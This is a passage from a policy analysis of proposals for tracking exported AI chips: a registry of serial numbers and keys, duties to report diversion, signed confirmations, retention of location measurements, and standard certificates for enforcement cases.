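BIS and Congress could close several of the gaps in this case before any servers ship. The simplest place to start is the chips' identity. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. For inspections, they suggest checking serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key. Judging from this case, the registry should also record each chip's public key beside its serial number, though they don't propose this. One BIS official could then link the log to the reseller's invoice, whereas prosecutors might otherwise need witnesses from the chipmaker and the server maker. The registry would need updating whenever a repair replaced a chip, and a leak would let competitors and thieves see who owns which chips.

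A duty to update would cover what happens after the sale. A 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, includes a duty to report diversion. That duty would fall on the Texas reseller, which may hear nothing after delivery, but not on the Kuala Lumpur company unless it also had a licence. Extending the duty to whoever holds the chips would close that gap, though this is again an inference. Like the existing duty to correct old statements, it would demand less of companies that never check. If BIS required everyone to check, its staff would have to read many reports about broken network connections.

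Huizenga's amendment calls for confirmations from companies but doesn't require a named individual to sign them. The worked case suggests that it should require a signature from someone who controls the data centre and can describe how they checked. Honest managers would have to spend time counting servers, and some would refuse to sign. A dishonest company could have a junior employee sign who trusts the inventory, and prosecutors would then be unable to show that the signatory knew the confirmation was false.

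Keeping the original measurements would let both sides check the distance calculation years later. Keeping them for five years would match the usual period for export records. If BIS required 20 measurements a day from each of the 512 chips, five years would produce about 18.7 million measurements, or roughly 2 GB at 100 bytes each, which would cost almost nothing to store. Security would be more expensive, because spies would also want a five-year record of where the world's AI chips are. Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, and Huizenga's amendment directs the department to clarify how its rules would apply there. The five-year period and the need to keep every measurement are inferences.

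A standard certificate could save work in routine cases. Avellar and Grunewald describe a fixed report for physical inspections, which lists the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. A similar form for timed checks, also an inference, could give the landmark server's position, the last test of its clock, the hash of the log and the error rate in local trials. Companies and courts would know what to expect, but a mistake in the template would reappear in every case that used it. In a criminal trial the defence could still insist on questioning the engineer, so the certificate would save work mainly in BIS's civil cases and on undisputed points.
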